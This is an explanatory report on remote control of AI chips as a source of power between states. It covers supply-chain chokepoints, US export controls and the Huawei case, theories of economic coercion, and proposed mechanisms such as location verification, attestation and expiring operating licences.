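# Remote Control of AI Hardware as a Source of Power Between States

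## Where AI hardware comes from and which states can control it

Remote control of AI hardware is the ability to locate, license or disable AI chips after they are sold. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres. Few companies can design or make these chips, and the governments of the countries where those companies are based can already decide which foreigners may buy them. Remote control would extend that power to chips that other countries have bought and come to rely on.

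The power depends on chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain with so few suppliers that buyers cannot soon replace those suppliers. A controlling state is one that can direct the firms at a chokepoint, by law or in practice. A dependent state is one whose users rely on a chokepoint that another state controls. AI hardware has several chokepoints in different countries.

### From design to data centre

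Engineers design a chip by laying out billions of transistors with specialised software, and the company that owns the design then pays a factory to make it. Nvidia is the largest designer, though its share depends on the measure. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts the company at about three-fifths of AI computing power, while Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese business report, gives it about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators, another name for AI chips. Google probably accounts for part of the gap, because it has designed chips mainly for its own data centres, and these add to the world's computing power but hardly show up as sales to others. Computing power is the better measure here because the question is how much of the world's capacity one government could affect.

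In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million of its H100 chips, or 65.5 percent of the total, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, with 132,000. Epoch AI, a research group, uses the same unit in its database *AI Chip Sales*. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. The result reflects the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. Four of these five designers are American, which gives the United States government authority over the companies behind about 97 percent of the computing power in the count.

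The factory prints the design onto discs of silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto the surface layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. They cost up to $380 million each, according to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. ASML also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and China was its largest market in 2025 because Chinese factories were buying these to make less advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports that 33 percent of the machines ASML sold that year went to China, 25 percent to South Korea, 22 percent to Taiwan and 12 percent to the United States. The Dutch government decides what ASML may export and has restricted sales since 2023. The Independent describes the restrictions as widely seen as part of an American policy towards China.

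Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a plant that makes chips for other companies. The leading foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC at 75 percent of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72 percent a year earlier, with Samsung of South Korea at 6 percent and China's SMIC at 5 percent. Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, forecasts a TSMC share of 44 percent for 2026, using a broader definition of the industry that includes companies making chips for themselves. Both figures cover processors for phones, cars and other products as well as AI chips. TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher than either figure, since Zeng names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which helps Google develop its chips, among the customers driving demand for the most advanced production. Taiwan's government has direct authority over TSMC.

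An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. Three companies supply it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix held 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) (the shares add up to more than 100 because of rounding). SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so South Korea has authority over the makers of more than four-fifths of the supply. The Chinese producer CXMT raised its share of the general market for working memory from 4 to 10 percent within a year, but Counterpoint lists no high-bandwidth memory sales by the company.

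The finished processors go into servers, and the servers into data centres, where ownership is again concentrated in American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held the most, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs itself. Many who use this hardware do not own it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rented most of their capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. These ownership estimates don't show where the chips are. An American company may well run a data centre in another country, and then both the American government and the host government have authority over it.

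### Export controls and the foreign direct product rule

Governments act at these chokepoints mainly through export controls, legal rules that require a government licence to send specified goods or technology to foreign places or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. It keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to deal with them. A listing is easier to impose than to lift, because a committee drawn from several departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

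The May 2020 rule in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) describes three ways goods can fall under American export controls. American goods can be covered wherever in the world they are. Foreign goods are covered if they contain more than a certain percentage of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with American technology, so a chip can need an American licence even if no part of it came from the United States and neither the buyer nor the seller is American.

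BIS applied this rule to Huawei in 2020. It had put the company and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List a year before, which cut Huawei off from most American goods. But Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed chips that TSMC made in Taiwan, and those chips could fall outside American jurisdiction.

BIS closed the gap in two steps. The May 2020 rule applied to chips that Huawei had designed if the foundry making them used essential equipment that was a product of specified American technology or software. The rule could therefore cover a chip made in Taiwan for Huawei because American software had helped to produce one of the foundry's machines, even if that machine came from a third country. When companies asked what "essential" meant, BIS answered that it covered any of the specified equipment used at any stage of production, including inspection and testing, which would make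 a single such testing machine enough to trigger the rule.

This still left Huawei free to buy chips that somebody else had designed. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition about design in its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). A supplier now needed a licence for any chip from such a plant if it knew that Huawei was a party to the deal, or that the chip would go into something Huawei made or bought. BIS would normally refuse the licence, but said it would consider case by case chips that could support only telecoms equipment older than 5G. It rejected an industry association's request to exempt chips made with decade-old methods.

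TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders on 15 May, the day the first rule took effect, and had until mid-September to ship what was already in production (Frumusanu, 2020, *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*). Samsung and SK Hynix faced the same September deadline unless they obtained an American licence (Bicheno, 2020, *Samsung set to cut off Huawei due to US sanctions*). Yu Chengdong, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said that the company's flagship phone processor would go out of production and called this a "huge loss" (Caixin, 2020, *Huawei Says Supply of Flagship Chipsets to End Under U.S. Sanctions*). According to TechCentral, he said Huawei's AI chips were affected too.

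Factories in Taiwan and South Korea could not ignore the American legal claim over them because they needed American supplies. This dependence gave the rule as much of its force as the statute did. TechCentral pointed out that HiSilicon designed its chips with software from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys, and that TSMC's plants contained American equipment. The political scientists Guillaume Beaumier and Madison Cartwright, whom Kellerman quotes, say that suppliers would have risked losing American software, designs and machinery if they had gone on serving Huawei.

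The control did not hold perfectly. In October 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei, a Taiwanese official told the news agency AFP. TSMC halted shipments to that customer and notified both the American and the Taiwanese authorities, Fortune (2024) reported. By notifying both, TSMC showed which governments it believed it had to answer to. The episode also shows a weakness in any control that operates at the point of sale, because the seller loses sight of the goods afterwards.

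### Control before and after the sale

Refusing a sale is the oldest and best-tested way for a controlling state to use its position, and the Huawei measure is an example. A refusal limits what a buyer can add but does not affect what it already has. Huawei could still launch a new phone with its most advanced processor in the autumn of 2020, although Yu said it would be the last such model. A country that stocks up in time can reduce the harm, at least while its equipment remains good enough.

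A controlling state can also withhold service or updates. Complex equipment needs spare parts, repairs and new software, and without them it becomes less reliable and less secure. After the 2019 listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a temporary licence that let companies keep supplying what Huawei needed to run existing networks and support phones already in use. In the same August 2020 rule, BIS let both permissions lapse and kept only one for cybersecurity research and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Businesses had objected. One warned that without security updates the millions of people who owned Huawei devices would be exposed, and a rural carriers' association said that as many as a quarter of rural carriers in the United States had Huawei equipment in their networks. Phones and masts did not stop working on the day the permissions ended, because the harm from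 withheld service builds up over time. Some of that harm threatened to fall on the United States itself.

Cloud computing makes this kind of control faster. A laboratory that rents its chips depends on the cloud company from hour to hour, so a government that can direct the company can cut the laboratory off without any special feature in the hardware.

The most direct method is to act on equipment already installed. Someone can slow or stop a machine from a distance by sending a command or by declining to renew a permission it needs. Remote disablement, or a "kill switch", would take effect at once and would work on stockpiled equipment as easily as on new purchases. The question of remote shut-off has also come up with ASML's lithography machines. For AI chips, acting on installed equipment is the least developed of these forms of control. Kellerman reports that Nvidia has confirmed its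 AI chips can collect and transmit data on their location, but being able to locate a chip is far from being able to stop it. Kellerman describes chips that shut themselves down outside an approved area as a proposal, and credits it to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

Not all of these chokepoints allow remote control. SK Hynix can refuse to sell memory, but it has little control over memory already installed in a customer's server. TSMC likewise has little control over chips it has delivered, unless it secretly altered them during manufacture. The designer, however, decides what security features a chip contains and normally signs its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. Kellerman similarly argues that Nvidia's design choices pass down to everyone who uses its chips. The power to refuse a sale is therefore spread over the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and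 the United States, whereas power over installed AI chips would belong overwhelmingly to the United States for as long as American firms lead in design.

### States that both control and depend

Almost every state in this supply chain controls something others need and also depends on other states. The Netherlands controls the only source of EUV machines but, like the rest of Europe, buys its advanced chips from abroad. ASML said in 2026 that it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe that year, according to DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*. The European Union has committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 percent by 2030, but estimates that Kellerman cites put it on course for 11.7 percent.

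Dutch control over ASML is also vulnerable to outside pressure. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would force allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls on China or face American restrictions on their chipmaking equipment. It would cover both the sale and servicing of certain DUV machines, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Western news agencies. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in late November that the country "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might end ASML's business in China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell,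 2026). Ma adds that Sjoerdsma was seeking help from Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill, and was considering countermeasures in case it passed.

Taiwan and South Korea are in a similar position. Their companies dominate fabrication and memory, but American controls on chipmaking supplies also apply to the plants that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. For some years the three companies had open-ended waivers, provided they met security requirements and gave the US government certain information. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States withdrew TSMC's waiver in September 2025.

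The United States depends on foreign suppliers for much of what makes its position valuable. Nvidia's designs are useful only once a foundry has made them into chips, and the leading foundry is in Taiwan. That foundry prints its finest patterns with Dutch machines, and the finished product needs memory that comes mostly from Korea. China depends on other states for the most advanced chips and for EUV machines, but it is a controlling state in rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and much chipmaking equipment.

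## How control of a supply becomes power over the buyer

A seller may have little power over a country that needs its goods if the country has other suppliers, or if the seller needs the income just as badly. Economists and political scientists have been asking since the 1940s when a supply does give the seller power, and most of their answers depend on what the buyer could do if the supply stopped.

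### Dependence between two countries

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His main example was Germany, which in the 1930s deliberately pursued what American Affairs calls "trade mastery" over smaller and weaker states. Any government can stop its trade with another country, but the damage is rarely equal. If a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 2 percent of the neighbour's imports, stopping the trade would put the small country in crisis but only inconvenience the neighbour. The small country therefore has reason to do what the large one wants even before any trade is stopped. Hirschman called this the influence effect of trade.

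He also described a supply effect, in which a country uses trade to build up stocks and moves its purchases towards reliable partners, so that others have less influence over it. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing at interest.co.nz, sees the same behaviour today as countries stockpile rare earths and try to become self-sufficient in semiconductors.

Keohane and Nye's *Power and interdependence* (2012, first published in 1977) makes the idea of dependence more exact by dividing it into sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly a change abroad hurts a country that carries on as before. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the country has adjusted. Two countries that import the same share of their oil are equally sensitive to an embargo, but if one can switch to another fuel cheaply, it is much less vulnerable. Similarly, a country that misses a delivery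 of AI chips may suffer at once but recover within months if another company can supply something comparable. If it has no other supplier, it is vulnerable, and a controlling state can exploit that dependence for years. Keohane and Nye warn against pushing such an advantage too far, because a vulnerable country may respond with force, as Japan did in 1941.

Vulnerability is hard to judge from ordinary trade figures. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), for example, finds that trade imbalances explain almost nothing about which of two countries has power over the other. It examines the wider network of trade for the source of that power.

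### Hubs that governments can use

Many economic networks run through a few hubs. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman explain how a state with authority over a hub can put pressure on countries with which it has little direct trade. The title refers to using such a position to spy on others or cut them off.

Hubs usually form for commercial reasons. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York developed its own system for sending payment instructions. European banks and its American competitors feared becoming dependent on it, so they built a shared system, SWIFT, which sent its first message in 1977. Every bank that joined made SWIFT more useful to the others and harder to leave. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries, and it had become a hub that governments could use.

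Whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. Before the First World War, for instance, Britain's position in shipping insurance and finance let its military planners see where strategic goods were going. Whoever controls a hub can also shut people out, which they call the chokepoint effect. This works best where there are only one or a few hubs and they are very hard to bypass.

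A state needs legal or physical authority over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, yet the European Union could direct it only when all the member states agreed on sanctions, because European financial regulation was fragmented. The United States, which had a strong sanctions office in its Treasury, had much more success. American law also let intelligence agencies collect data from technology and telecoms companies, but the government had no comparable means of making those companies cut other countries off from the internet.

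The United States already has much of what the theory requires for AI chips, because it has authority over the leading designers and an agency, BIS, whose rules apply abroad. But a chip can work for years in a foreign data centre without its designer learning anything about it, whereas every SWIFT payment message passes through SWIFT. To watch chips after the sale, the United States would need a feature such as location verification, a technical check on roughly where a chip is. Rented computing power is closer to SWIFT, because the cloud company stays involved.

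The theory does not apply to every market. Farrell and Newman give oil as an exception, because it has enough sellers that no single point controls the trade.

### Leverage across the chip supply chain

In 2019 the United States accounted for only 13 percent of world trade in assembled chips, compared with 53 percent for China, yet a year later it cut Huawei off from foundries in Taiwan and South Korea. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, explain this by treating the industry as four connected networks: design, raw materials, production equipment and assembled chips. Trade statistics barely capture the exchange of designs, so the researchers measured the design network by counting how often patents from one country cited patents from another. The United States was by far the most central country in that network, and American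 companies also held more than 95 percent of the market for chip-design software.

The foreign direct product rule let the American government use its strong position in chip design to control the trade in finished chips, where its position was weak. Beaumier and Cartwright call this cross-network weaponization. It works only if the state's law reaches beyond its borders and the countries under pressure together control the next hub. If another country had been able to run advanced foundries without American technology, Huawei could have turned to it for chips. Huawei's chairman put the cost at $30 billion a year, and the company fell from second place in world smartphone sales to outside the top five.

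Japan had tried something similar in 2019 and failed. During a dispute over compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies in the Second World War, it tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Estimates at the time were that Japan made as much as 70 percent of the world's supply of one of them, hydrogen fluoride, and 90 percent of the other two. But South Korea bought more hydrogen fluoride from China and rebuilt its own capacity to purify it, with help from Japanese firms. Other Japanese firms moved production abroad to avoid the restrictions. By 2021 South Korea's chip exports were only 1.2 percent below their 2018 peak.

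Japanese companies owned the know-how and could take it elsewhere. Japan also had no hold over the other countries that could supply the chemicals instead, whereas the United States had one over Taiwan and South Korea. The evidence of a switch is best for hydrogen fluoride. The trade categories for the other two chemicals are too broad to show it, so Beaumier and Cartwright infer it partly from the recovery in chip exports.

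The contrast fits *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, in which the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that this power comes from a state's ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. A foundry might find a substitute for one American product, but it would struggle to replace its American software and several kinds of American machine at once.

### How much a supplier's share matters

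In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the same economists, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), worked out how a supplier's share translates into power. They start from a buyer that combines similar products from several foreign suppliers. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily the buyer can switch between them. If one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to the others', the buyer's purchases from it fall by about *s* percent relative to its purchases from the others. A high *s* means the products are close substitutes.

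The standard way to measure the cost of such a mix is a price index:

P = (a₁p₁^(1−s) + a₂p₂^(1−s) + …)^(1/(1−s))

Each *p* is a supplier's price, and each *a* reflects how useful its product is to the buyer. A supplier's term, divided by the sum of all the terms, equals its share of the buyer's spending, *w*. If that supplier withdraws, the sum shrinks to 1 − *w* of what it was, and the price index therefore rises by a factor of:

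(1 − w)^(−1/(s−1))

The table shows this calculation for three shares. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods, and the middle column shows an intermediate case.

| Share of the supplier that withdraws | s = 1.78 | s = 3 | s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 85% | 11.4 times | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 46.6 times | 4.5 times | 1.8 times |

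With an elasticity of 3, losing a supplier that has 95 percent of the market makes the input about four and a half times as expensive. If rivals raise their combined share from 5 to 15 percent, the factor drops to 2.6, because the extra ten percentage points triple what the buyer can fall back on. The same gain would matter much less if rivals already held half the market, since it would only raise their share from 50 to 60 percent.

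The rivals do not gain the power that the dominant supplier loses. If they withdrew their 15 percent, the index would rise by only 8 percent. A dependent state can therefore get considerable security from a modest second source without becoming dependent on it instead. Hirschman had already advised small trading countries not to let any single great power have too large a share of their trade. The formula suggests acting first where one supplier provides nearly everything.

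AI chips are close to that extreme. American companies designed about 97 percent of the computing power in the count of late-2025 shipments cited earlier. If *w* is 97 percent and the elasticity is 3, the factor is 5.8. If the rivals' share rose from 3 to 13 percent, the factor would fall to 2.8. These numbers are only illustrative, since the count covers the whole world and leaves out some producers, and the true elasticity could be quite different.

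Clayton and colleagues define power over a buyer as the share of profit it would lose if it lost the supplier. That share depends on how much the input's price would rise, how much the buyer spends on the input, and whether it has a supplier at home. With an elasticity of 3 and their assumed returns to scale, a firm that devotes 5 percent of its spending to an input bought entirely from abroad would lose about 26 percent of its profit if it lost a supplier with a 95 percent share. The loss would be 17 percent if the supplier's share were 85 percent, and 7 percent if it were 50 percent. Domestic suppliers would reduce all three losses.

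In the calculation, the buyer can shift its purchases among existing suppliers but has no time to create new ones. The actual harm could be greater than calculated in the first weeks, when contracts and equipment are hard to change, and smaller after several years. This helps explain the Japanese failure. Japan's seemingly overwhelming market shares counted only companies that were already selling, and South Korea brought in new suppliers. The formula also covers only purchases, so it understates the power of a state that could disable chips the buyer already has.

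### Threats, promises and substitutes

Suppose a country's firms earn 100 with imported chips and would earn 40 without them. The state that controls the supply can demand concessions worth up to 60, because the firms would do better to refuse anything more. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, the state demands the full amount, the firms accept, and the state never has to cut anyone off. TSMC reacted similarly in 2020, when it gave up Huawei's orders and kept its American supplies. A list of imposed sanctions will therefore omit many of the threats that worked.

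The threat works only if the firms believe it. The model makes it credible by assuming that each firm is so small that the controlling state loses nothing by punishing it. Cutting off a whole country, or a customer as large as Huawei, means losing significant sales, so the target may reasonably doubt that the state will do it.

A different problem arises if the threat is too believable. Suppose the country could have earned 60 by developing its own chips from the start, but it imported foreign ones because they were better and raised the total to 100. Its own industry then lost customers and investment, so without the foreign chips it would now earn only 40. The controlling state can take 60 and leave the country with 40, less than it would have earned with its own chips. A government that expects this will build its own chips and settle for 60, even though importing could have produced 100.

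Both sides would gain if the controlling state promised to take only 20. The country would keep 80, and the controlling state would get 20 instead of nothing. But once the country depends on imports, the state could still demand 60, and it is hard to see what would stop it. Governments can change their own rules, and their successors may not feel bound by earlier promises. BIS, for example, let its temporary licence for Huawei's existing equipment lapse.

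In their simplest model, Clayton and colleagues find that buyers stop using the dominant supplier altogether. They consider this result extreme, but in their more general model buyers still have an incentive to move away from the supplier. Departures can also lead to more departures. A payment system, for example, becomes less useful as users leave, which gives those who remain another reason to go. A controlling state can slow this by accepting limits on itself, and Clayton and colleagues interpret international organisations such as the World Trade Organization partly as a way of doing so. They think that both the United States under Trump and China under Xi may have become less committed to such limits, and that other countries are reconsidering their dependence as a result.

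Fear of being cut off can be enough to make a country look for substitutes. After the Ukraine crisis of 2014, Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT but did not do so at the time. Putin said that year that more and more countries were setting up alternative payment systems, and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". According to Farrell and Newman, American action against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 seems to have led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They argue that allies would pose a greater danger to American power, because European countries control important hubs themselves or could build credible alternatives.

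Substitution isn't automatic, however. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, argues that durable economic power tends to entrench itself. A dominant state can sell its products cheaply to discourage rivals, or require buyers to purchase less from domestic producers in exchange for access. Users also tend to stay with a hub until the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. South Korea needed about two years to recover from losing a few chemicals, and a country replacing advanced AI chips would have to reproduce much more of the supply chain.

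### Doubts about economic coercion

Many scholars doubt that economic pressure achieves much, including Robert Pape, who titled a 1997 article *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*. Farrell and Newman reply that research on sanctions has mostly studied states that closed their own markets to a target, which could still trade with everyone else. A state that controls a hub can also cut off those alternatives. Their reply is fair where a hub exists, but Japan's experience shows that a government can easily believe it controls one when it does not.

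Coercion also hurts the state that uses it. After the first restrictions on Huawei in 2019, the Semiconductor Industry Association told the Trump administration that American chipmakers could end up worse off because their foreign competitors could still sell to Huawei. The US Bureau of Industry and Security addressed part of this complaint in 2020 by extending the restrictions to those competitors. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea then lost sales too, but the American companies did not get theirs back.

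Dependence can also run in both directions. Keohane and Nye expected global networks to develop several hubs and become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman think the opposite has happened in finance and on the internet. The chip industry gives some support to both views, since Beaumier and Cartwright found that no country was central in more than one of their four networks. An article in War on the Rocks compares the industry to a Roman formation of interlocked shields. If that is right, a state that used its chokepoint against another member of the group would soon damage its own industry. Bai's *Transmitting Weaponized Interdependence* makes a related point about South Korea. Its memory producers have to carry out American measures against China, but they are also critical suppliers. The United States needs their cooperation, which gives them some room to bargain.

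*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) summarises the political scientist David Baldwin's objection to how sceptics measure success. Because targets almost never comply in full, he argued, pressure should be judged against what would have happened without it and what the other options would have cost. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, similarly defines the power as a bargaining advantage, which is much weaker than the ability to dictate.

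The Huawei measures achieved a great deal by Baldwin's standard, because it is hard to think of another peaceful step that would have cost the company $30 billion a year. But they are better evidence that the United States can weaken a foreign company than that it can change a foreign government's policy. A state that only wants to deny a rival advanced chips does not need the rival to agree to anything. If it wants a concession, the rival government has to decide that conceding would be less harmful than going without the chips, and it has to believe that agreeing will not immediately bring another demand.

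## How a chip can be located, licensed or disabled from a distance

To use installed chips as leverage, a controlling state would have to know where they are and be able to stop them. Nvidia already has software that can check the location of its newer chips. Most methods of stopping chips are still only designs, and they differ in how fast they would act and how much they would depend on the owner's cooperation.

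### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Location verification works because no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back. The server checks the signature and times the exchange. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 6 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,200 km and the chip is within about 600 km of the landmark.

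The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance implied by the reply time, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. A slow reply proves little, since it could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a busy network. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden location unless the timing rules that out. Each landmark gives a circle that must contain the chip, so using several narrows its location to the area where the circles overlap.

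A rough location is often enough for export controls. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a landmark in Kuala Lumpur could not receive a reply from Hainan in less than about 19 milliseconds. A faster reply would rule out Hainan, and almost all of China is farther away. The method is much less useful near a border.

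Claims about accuracy vary. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles (100 km) and says this is enough to identify the country with near-perfect accuracy. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that also supports the bill, says about 50 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the figure at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took it from another news report. These figures can all be right, because a best case should be better than a median. Timing is evidently better at ruling out locations than at pinpointing a chip. In a small test, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used timing to check 11 false data-centre locations, excluding nine and accepting the true one.

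*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS, found timing to be the most promising way to verify a chip's location. The method is cheap by the industry's standards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

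Researchers first demonstrated a simple version on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia now offers its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which combines communication delays with other server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, and said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of what Nvidia has sold, since it shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in one quarter of 2025.

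Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond to a landmark, so location verification would miss a diversion during shipping until somebody switched the chip on and connected it. Location verification also doesn't show who is using a chip. A data centre in a permitted country can rent its computing power to a customer in a forbidden one, and every chip would still pass the check.

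### How a chip proves its identity

A timed reply helps locate a chip only if the landmark can verify that the chip sent it. This is done through attestation, in which the chip signs a report of its identity and the software it runs.

The signature depends on a pair of linked keys. A private key produces signatures, and a public key lets anyone check them but not produce them. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture. During a check, the chip measures its firmware and settings, signs the measurements, and sends them to a verification service that Nvidia runs. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware. If someone has altered the firmware, the values differ and the chip fails the check. Fleet Intelligence repeats the check daily or whenever the customer asks.

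Nvidia's attestation began with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, according to the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). Intel lists the H100 and the B200, from the later Blackwell generation, as able to produce signed reports for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. Nvidia is extending attestation to whole racks of its newest generation, Vera Rubin. Its Fleet Intelligence tool can monitor the health of Hopper chips, but supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia's most reliable form of tracking therefore doesn't cover much of the equipment that countries bought in earlier years.

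A chip that passes is genuine and runs approved firmware. The test does not show what the chip is computing, and failing it does not stop the chip. Nvidia describes the data-gathering program as read-only and has published its source code, so customers can check that it changes nothing on their machines.

The stored key is the weak point, because anyone who obtained it could impersonate the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a GPU by its physical peculiarities instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of the GPUs in small tests, but a working system would have to tell millions apart.

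### Licences that expire

An operating licence goes further, because the chip needs it to run at full speed. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, gave an early and influential outline. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a valid licence, and block the chip if either was missing. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. CNAS compared these licences to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and proposed them mainly for enforcing export controls.

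In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, the provider writes a licence, a short digital file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and permits a certain amount of work. The provider signs the file with its private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can change, so it can recognise a genuine licence without contacting anyone. A meter then counts the work done, perhaps in clock cycles or energy used. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence. Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions of its processors, under the name Intel On Demand, but a licence for the basic operation of an AI chip would give the provider far more power.

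A chip does not need an internet connection to receive a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls the licensing mechanism a "pause button" for AI development, notes that a licence could arrive on physical media. A secret or military data centre cut off from outside networks could still receive its licences, and would still depend on them.

Later designs are meant to make the check harder to remove. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could enforce many kinds of rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a general operating licence.

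*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a separate design that spreads the licence check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits would each control a simple but essential operation. Each circuit generates a random number and waits for a licence made for that number. A valid licence adds to the circuit's allowance of operations, each operation reduces it, and when it reaches zero the operation stops working. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. One circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on a chip like the H100.

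Neither design is close to mass production. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates software location checks as near-term but says built-in off-switches still require research and development. CNAS estimated that its scheme would take leading companies 18 months to four years of serious work. Ansari cites a further four years before enough chips in use have such features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects more secure chips to take at least two years. It suggests separate devices attached to existing chips could be ready sooner, after one to two years of development and another year to produce and install them. CNAS also thought a firmware update could bring an early, weaker form of licence to chips made without the full hardware.

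Determined owners may resist any of these mechanisms, and they have physical possession of the hardware. CNAS warned that manufacturers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ansari thinks the goal should be to ensure that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, rather than to prevent it completely. That would work with a company that fears prosecution, but a hostile government might not care about being caught. Licences might therefore give the United States more dependable power over its allies, whose companies generally obey American rules, than over the rivals usually cited as the reason for licensing.

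### Why a stop command is less reliable

Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip. The kill switch of popular imagination is a signal that turns a working chip off, so an owner who blocks the signal can keep the chip running. If the owner blocks a licence renewal, the chip stops working when the current licence expires.

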